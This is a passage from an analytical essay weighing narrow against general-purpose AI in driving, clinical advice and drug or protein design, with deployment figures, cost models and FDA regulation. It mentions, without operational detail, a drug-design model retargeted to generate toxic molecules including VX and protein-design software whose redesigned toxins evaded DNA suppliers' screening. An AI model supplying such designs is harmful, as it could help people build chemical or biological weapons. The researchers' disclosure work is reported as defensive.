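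That argument concerns deliberate deception, whereas the trading programs amplified one another's behaviour without any intent to deceive. Drexler also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to create, and says the problem needs more research. In 2010, the futures exchange stopped the fall with an automatic five-second trading pause, a safeguard that applied to the market as a whole. Other networks of narrow systems may need a similar safeguard, and somebody would have to be responsible for it.

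### Rare situations and broad knowledge

Critics of narrow systems can argue that handling unusual situations takes general knowledge. Waymo's vision-language model, for example, recognises a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, and a driver who has never seen a burning car still knows that fire is dangerous. Engineers could train a narrow system on burning cars, but it might then meet something else it was not trained on, such as a loose horse or a police officer directing traffic the wrong way round a roundabout. Aguirre concedes that narrowness can make a system weak in unusual cases.

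Drexler offers the good reply that a system can have broad knowledge and a bounded task. A translation program works better if it has learned something about sport, chemistry and history, but its output is still only a translation. Drexler expects broad knowledge to be useful in driving too, and not dangerous in itself. In a car, such knowledge can influence only the steering, speed and signals, and a guard can check some of those outputs with simple rules. The reply does not help with testing, because engineers cannot list everything a broadly trained component might get wrong.

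A system with a narrow ODD creates a further problem because it leaves the difficult conditions to a human, who may take over late or drive badly at first. Some invented figures show how this could cancel out the system's benefits. Suppose people cause one injury per million hours in ordinary conditions and ten in difficult conditions, which make up 5% of their driving. Their overall rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per million hours.

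A system that handles only the ordinary conditions, ten times as safely, reduces this to

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.6.

But if late takeovers and lack of practice raise the drivers' rate in difficult conditions from 10 to 28, the total becomes

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 28 ≈ 1.5,

which is slightly worse than having no system. The maker's own figures could still show a tenfold improvement, because the additional injuries happen after the system has handed over. To find out whether the system helps, researchers would have to measure whole journeys.

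Sometimes nobody is available to take over, for example when a car stops in its lane or an assistant refuses a question at two in the morning. A broader system might handle these cases better, but it might also fail without warning, in which case a handover or refusal would have been safer.

### Narrow tools that are dangerous

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had altered a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and a design is only one step towards a weapon. Biological design tools raise similar concerns. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite known toxins in ways that DNA suppliers' screening programs often missed, and they worked with the suppliers on a remedy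 before publishing.

Both kinds of tool have a narrow function and almost no autonomy. The danger comes from their capability in one field and from who can use them. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and does not claim that they are safe. Drexler likewise warns that AI services could help people who intend harm.

Narrowness helps somewhat here. The maker of a molecule-design program can work out how someone might misuse it, sell it only to known laboratories and keep records of its use. A general-purpose model raises the same concern along with many others, and it might help an unskilled person operate the specialised tool. But a maker that lets anyone download a narrow tool loses control over who uses it. For these hazards, restrictions on access and screening by DNA suppliers matter more than whether the model is narrow or general-purpose.

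### What people would go without

Drexler and Aguirre both doubt that people need one highly capable general agent. Drexler points out that people value AI for particular services, such as driving or designing a spacecraft, and no single service requires every skill. Aguirre would give biologists and doctors better tools instead of trying to replace them, and thinks society might lose "surprisingly little" by doing so. Specialised systems may also be more efficient for stable, well-understood tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) holds that on such tasks a hand-tuned specialised system will outperform any general-purpose system given the same amount of computing, though it argues that the field should not stop there.

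Together, however, Drexler's services would do everything a general agent could do, including develop new services, so they would not be a narrow alternative to general AI. Drexler acknowledges that they would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and he sees no sharp boundary between services and agents. His proposal is a good argument for building general abilities out of separate, testable parts, but a much weaker argument for doing without those abilities.

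Somebody also has to build each narrow tool, and a small clinic cannot commission one for every problem its patients bring. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 visits. Clinicians who had an assistant based on a general-purpose model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits. Patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups, and OpenAI was assessing its own model. Even so, the results are evidence that clinicians would make more errors if general-purpose models were banned from clinics.

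Aguirre accepts that slower progress against disease would be "a real cost" of avoiding the most powerful general systems. He still argues for waiting, because society can build such a system later but might not recover from a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a risk is severe and nobody knows how likely it is.

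A simple calculation shows what the argument for waiting depends on. Suppose a general system would provide one unit of benefit a year for 100 years, and building it now carries a 5% risk of losing all of that. The expected loss is

0.05 × 100 = 5 units,

so a delay that removed the risk would be worthwhile if it lasted less than five years. If the catastrophe would also destroy what people already have, a longer delay would be justified. If the risk is only 0.1%, the limit falls to about five weeks. Aguirre writes that almost everyone would still receive the benefits after a delay, but people who die in the meantime would not. The calculation applies to highly capable, autonomous general systems, and it would be a poor reason to keep a question-answering assistant out of a pharmacy.

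### Driving

A narrow function is clearly preferable for driving. A car does not need to write code or give legal advice, so passengers lose almost nothing if it can only drive. A car's safety record is also much easier to measure than a general-purpose model's. Carmakers should still use broad training if it helps the car to recognise a burning vehicle, provided they test the complete car.

The case for limiting autonomy is weaker. The crash records of Waymo's driverless taxis and of partially automated cars cover different roads and use different methods, so they cannot be compared fairly. But they give no reason to think that keeping a human in charge is generally safer. Bengio and colleagues also accept that narrow agents such as self-driving cars might operate safely if their limited capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough.

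A car that drives itself throughout a wide operational design domain (ODD) could be better than one that often hands control back to the driver. Its makers would still need evidence that it is safe in each condition they add, and they should keep the ODD narrower until they have that evidence.

### Clinical advice

Clinical questions are harder to confine. A patient may have four illnesses, take nine medicines and describe a symptom that fits none of them. The interaction checker can compare the medicines in pairs, but it can't determine whether an interaction matters for this patient. It may therefore give so many warnings that people stop reading them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

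The hospital should still use narrow software for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a dose exceeds the listed maximum. For open questions, an assistant based on a general-purpose model may be the better choice, because the realistic alternative is often a hurried search. The hospital should limit what the assistant can do on its own much more strictly than the range of topics it can cover. The assistant can discuss many illnesses but should not change a prescription, because its errors are hard to measure and hard for a guard to catch.

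This conclusion applies to professionals and may not extend to the public. A pharmacist is more likely than an untrained person to know which details to give a model and to notice an implausible answer. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a comparison group using any method they chose. Newer models may do better, but a model's score when working alone was a very poor guide to how well it helped untrained people.

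### Facts and tolerance for risk

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers could count injuries over whole journeys to find out whether narrow automation makes people drive worse after a handover. Hospitals could compare pharmacists who use the assistant with those who use only reference books and interaction checkers. Engineers could look for shared suppliers and components to see whether apparently separate systems would fail together.

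Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the figures. In the example of the 100 organisations, separate systems and a shared model cause the same average number of failures. Choosing the separate systems means accepting frequent small losses to avoid a rare large one. That is usually wise when the organisations depend on one another for help, but the average alone cannot justify it.

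The risk of losing control of a very capable general system involves both kinds of disagreement. Its probability is a factual matter, but there is no record from which to calculate it, so people have to decide how to act without a reliable number. Relins and Birks, who face a milder version of this problem in policing, want police forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers know how to evaluate them there. A pause would be bearable because police officers mostly have other ways to do the same work. But a rural clinic with no specialist might reasonably accept an error rate that a teaching hospital would refuse, because its patients may otherwise get no advice.

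## Whether narrow systems will dominate deployment

Any forecast of whether narrow systems will dominate deployment needs a definition of "dominate". If most clinics accept a general-purpose assistant that a teaching hospital would refuse, general-purpose AI will dominate medicine by number of sites, even if the hospital is right to refuse it.

### Four ways to count

Whether narrow systems will dominate deployment depends on whether we count installed systems, users, revenue or decisions with serious consequences. Narrow systems almost certainly lead by number installed, since they include software that detects faces in phone cameras and software that screens card payments for fraud. General-purpose models probably lead by number of users if we count only people who deliberately turn to an AI system for help.

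Revenue is hard to compare because narrow functions are often sold as part of a larger product. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that hands-free driver assistance is a premium feature or a subscription in the United States but often comes with the base model in China. The same function therefore produces visible revenue in the United States and almost none in China.

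For safety, the most useful measure of deployment would be the number of serious decisions each kind of system makes, but nobody counts them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and that more than 70% were unrelated to work. That is tens of thousands of messages for every ride in a Waymo taxi. These counts leave out how much harm an error could do, since a driving error on any of those rides could kill someone and a badly written birthday poem could not.

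### Cars and taxis

About half the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed while the driver supervised, compared with less than 1% ten years earlier, according to the IEA. Annual sales are roughly 80 million cars, so this amounts to around 40 million new systems in a year. Most work mainly on motorways and require the driver's hands on the wheel. More advanced hands-free versions were in 10% of the cars sold in China and 6% of those sold in the United States. These figures include cars whose owners never switch the systems on.

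The world's fleet of driverless taxis more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities. An AFP report in The Korea Herald places all 8,000 in China and the United States. The IEA gives 8,000 as the global total but says that commercial services are concentrated in those two countries, with some in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, so the difference between the two accounts is probably small.

Waymo alone had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. It intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars carried no passengers for nearly half their miles,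 so mileage overstates how much transport the service provides.

Driverless taxis can become common in one city while remaining rare worldwide. In San Francisco, Waymo overtook Lyft in 2025 as the second most-used ride-hailing service. But Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek report from March 2026, compares Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week with Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025. At its weekly rate, Waymo would provide 26 million rides a year, or about one for every 520 Uber trips.

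All these driving systems are narrow. General-purpose AI hardly competes with them, because companies that put large models in cars, such as Wayve and NVIDIA, restrict those models to driving.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,614 authorised AI devices by September 2026, including 1,230 for radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Mesko writes that none uses a large language model or any other generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text or images. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device with generative AI.

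UpDoc's software appears to contradict this. In June 2026, the company announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with large language models that deal directly with patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA had cleared an UpDoc product in December 2025 that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says that patients can report their blood sugar by voice or text, but it does not mention a language model. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. Any update under the approved plan for changes must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

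Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances, could not tell whether UpDoc's announcement concerned this product or a newer one. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes the likely design as a conversational layer around a fixed dosing protocol. If that is right, the language model cannot invent a dose, but it could mishear a blood sugar of 115 as 150, and the protocol would then produce the wrong instruction even though it worked correctly. In either case, UpDoc's FDA clearance covers a limited job, not general medical advice.

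Some narrow devices contain broadly trained models. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, mentions an Aidoc product, cleared in 2026, that uses a foundation model for triage (deciding which patients need attention first).

The length of the FDA's list of AI devices does not show how much hospitals use them or whether patients benefit. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

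The list also omits general-purpose models that people already use for medical purposes. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that guidance issued in January 2026 could allow wider use of language models in radiology. The FDA does not currently regulate consumer chatbots, but in a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Although narrow systems dominate authorised medical AI, they may not provide most of the medical advice that people get from AI.

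### How widely people use general models

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week. The general-purpose product had launched less than three years earlier. Weekly users are a crude measure, since someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with the model all day.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at about 18% at the end of that year. Many of McKinsey's respondents work at large companies, whereas the Census Bureau samples firms of all sizes, most of which are small. Both surveys cover AI in general, so some of these firms may use only narrow tools.

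### Scale against specialisation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known reason to expect general methods to win. He observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Programs that relied on search and learning eventually outperformed them, and kept improving as computing became cheaper.

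Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, and it does not imply that one system should do many jobs. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, but it could still only play Go. A forecaster who predicts that general-purpose models will replace narrow ones also has to show that training on many tasks produces better results on each task, or good enough results at a lower cost.

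*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised OpenAI model with a later general-purpose one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, after giving it extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many answers to submit. It finished in the 49th percentile. The general-purpose model, o3, later earned a gold-medal score on the same problems without a hand-designed procedure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 also benefited from several months of other improvements. Even so, a company that pays to specialise today's model runs the risk that next year's general model will overtake it.

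In chess, narrow programs have played far better than general-purpose language models. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated its rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a weak club player. Free programs that only play chess have been stronger than any human for many years. Newer language models may play much better, but they can also run a chess program to find a good move. The user would then see a general-purpose assistant while a narrow program chose the moves, and a forecaster would have to decide whether to count the assistant or the chess program.

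### Systems that act

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. Agents are faster and cheaper because a person doesn't have to approve each step. Branwen also expected them to become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem.

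The taxi business supports the economic part of this argument. According to the IEA, the driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, and only a driverless system can remove that cost. Driverless taxis are still more expensive than other ride-hailing in the United States and China, but the gap has narrowed. Waymo's first commercial vehicle cost more than $100,000, and the company has since cut that to around $70,000. Baidu says it can build a driverless taxi for less than $30,000.

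In private cars, by contrast, carmakers outside China are dropping Level 3 in favour of more capable Level 2 systems. Greater autonomy is worth less to an owner who must stay ready to take over than to a taxi company, because the owner saves no wages.

Branwen's argument is about autonomy, so it gives little reason to expect general-purpose systems to replace narrow ones. A driverless taxi operates autonomously but does only one job. A single office task, however, may involve reading an email, correcting a spreadsheet and booking a train, so an agent that does the whole task needs a range of abilities as well as autonomy.

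### Small models inside agents

Many steps within such a task may still be narrow. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted command. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. By that definition, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) counted as small in 2025.

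"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. It suggests that companies record what a large model does, train small models on those records, and keep the large model for steps that need general reasoning or open conversation.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a large model, each costing one unit. If a small model that costs a twentieth as much takes over 80 of them, the total falls from 100 to

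80 × 0.05 + 20 × 1 = 24.

The small model handles 80% of the calls but accounts for only 17% of the spending, so whether small models dominate this agent depends on whether a forecaster counts calls or revenue. If the large model has to redo 10 of the 80 calls, total spending rises to 34, so the saving also depends on how often the small model fails.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells chips for running models of every size, and its own small models are part of the evidence. The paper states that its views are its authors' alone. Its conclusion does not obviously favour NVIDIA, since large models need more chips.

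The performance comparisons in Belcak and colleagues' paper support a limited claim. A Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools, but that is one skill, and both larger models date from 2024. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. The paper acknowledges evidence that large models outperform small ones of the same generation, even on specialised tasks. But a company whose task stays the same only needs a model that is good enough, and the smallest such model keeps getting smaller. Companies may therefore use large models for most new tasks and later move many of those tasks to small ones.

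Small models also save time. A car at 110 km/h travels about 15 m in the half-second a distant data centre might take to reply, so the model driving it has to run on board.

A small model can still be general-purpose, since people can use a small chatbot for almost anything. The argument for small models is mostly about cost. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends them as the default for agents but would leave difficult safety-critical judgements to large models. Engineers who want to guard dangerous decisions with simple, testable components would do nearly the opposite.

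### When assurance costs more than development

A simple model shows how the cost of assurance could decide between the two kinds of system. All its figures are invented. Suppose companies want AI for n different uses. They can share one general-purpose model that costs G to develop, or build a narrow system for each use at a cost of d. They also have to assure each use, at a cost of a_g with the general model or a_n with a narrow system. The totals are

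general route: G + n × a_g

narrow route: n × (d + a_n).

The general route is cheaper when

n > G/(d + a_n − a_g),

provided that d + a_n − a_g is positive. This denominator is what each use saves by relying on the shared model. If it is zero or negative, no number of uses can repay G, and the narrow route is always cheaper.

The table sets G at $1 billion and d at $5 million. Each row assumes that all the uses are of the same kind.

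| Kind of use | Assurance, narrow (a_n) | Assurance, general (a_g) | Saving per use | General route is cheaper with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $5 million | More than 200 uses |
| Answering pharmacists' questions | $2 million | $6 million | $1 million | More than 1,000 uses |
| Setting insulin doses | $3 million | $10 million | −$2 million | No number of uses |

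Real markets include a mix of these uses. Once revenue from letter-writing and similar work has covered the cost of the general model, a supplier with another use for it compares only its own costs. The pharmacists' supplier would choose the general model if the developer charged less than $1 million for access, even if nobody else wanted a pharmacy assistant. The maker of the insulin product would choose the narrow route even if access were free.

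Running costs can change the result. A service that handles 100 million requests a year would pay $1 million at one cent per request, but $50,000 with a small model that costs a twentieth as much. Suppliers can also build a narrow system by adapting a general model, which lowers d and favors the narrow route. They can reduce a_g by giving the general model less to do, as UpDoc appears to have done by using fixed rules to set the dose.

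### Certification and liability

Regulators partly determine the cost of assurance, and in American medicine their rules favour familiar, narrow functions. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. UpDoc compared its insulin software with d-Nav, an earlier product with the same intended use, and the FDA's summary lists no clinical study. The maker of a general medical adviser would struggle to find an equivalent existing product.

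The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make it harder to confine a product to its intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is considering assessing these devices much as doctors are assessed, with standard tests, then checks in more realistic clinical settings, then monitoring in use. It would evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Each new device would therefore need its own assessment, and might need another whenever the model's developer updated the model.

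The discussion paper also raises the possibility of a confidential file in which the developer of a general-purpose model describes its training data, known failures and safeguards. With permission, every device maker that used the model could refer to the same file. In the cost formula, this would move part of a_g into G. But the file would be voluntary, and developers may have little reason to disclose so much.

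The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes the idea because companies could delay paying for some of the evidence until they had sales. That would make generative products cheaper to launch, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

Level 2 driving automation is easier to sell than Level 3 because the driver stays responsible. In a Level 3 car, legal responsibility shifts to the manufacturer while the system is driving, and the IEA adds that duplicate equipment and differing national rules raise the cost further. Driverless taxi companies also accept responsibility, but they own the cars, choose where they operate and never have to hand control to a passenger.

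Developers of general-purpose models are often in a position closer to a Level 2 carmaker's, because they tell users to check the answers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may shift some of the cost back to them. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. This should favour systems whose risk insurers can calculate. Insurers can use Waymo's crash record for this, but chatbot developers have no comparable data.

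Strict rules for medical devices could also drive people towards products that nobody has assured. If a regulator requires extensive assurance for a clinical assistant but none for a consumer chatbot, the chatbot will be cheaper and easier for patients to get. A company's choice depends on the assurance it actually has to pay for, which costs almost nothing for many general-purpose products.

### The next ten years

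The IEA cites estimates that 700,000 to 3 million driverless taxis will operate worldwide in 2035, in 40 to 80 cities. It does not say who made the estimates, though The Korea Herald calls them the IEA's own forecast. From 8,000 vehicles, the fleet would have to grow by 56% a year for ten years to reach the lower figure and 81% a year to reach the higher one. It grew faster than that in 2025, but from a small base, and companies need to test their vehicles and get approval in each city. Even 3 million would be a small fraction of the world's taxi and ride-hailing fleet.

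The business case for driverless lorries is clearer. Companies can run them between depots on predictable motorway routes, and the IEA cites an estimate that up to a quarter of the lorries sold for this work in the United States, Europe and China could be autonomous by 2035. A narrow operational design domain helped make Level 3 cars unattractive because owners need to drive wherever their errands take them. It matters much less to a freight company, which can choose routes that stay inside the domain.

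Narrow systems will probably continue to dominate driving, and most medical functions that need FDA authorisation, into the 2030s. Most people who knowingly use AI will probably continue to use general-purpose models. These models will probably also continue to receive most of the spending on AI for writing, programming and office work, where mistakes usually do little harm and one model can serve thousands of uses. Small specialised models may take over many of the individual steps in this work without earning most of the revenue.

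The forecast is least certain for work such as medical or legal advice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm but many products reach users without a regulator's review. General-purpose models are likely to spread there first, because companies can sell them before anyone has measured the harm. Court judgments or insurance prices could reverse that spread by making companies pay for assurance. FDA authorisation of an assistant for open-ended clinical questions would suggest that general-purpose models can keep spreading, because it would show that a company had found an affordable way to assure one.
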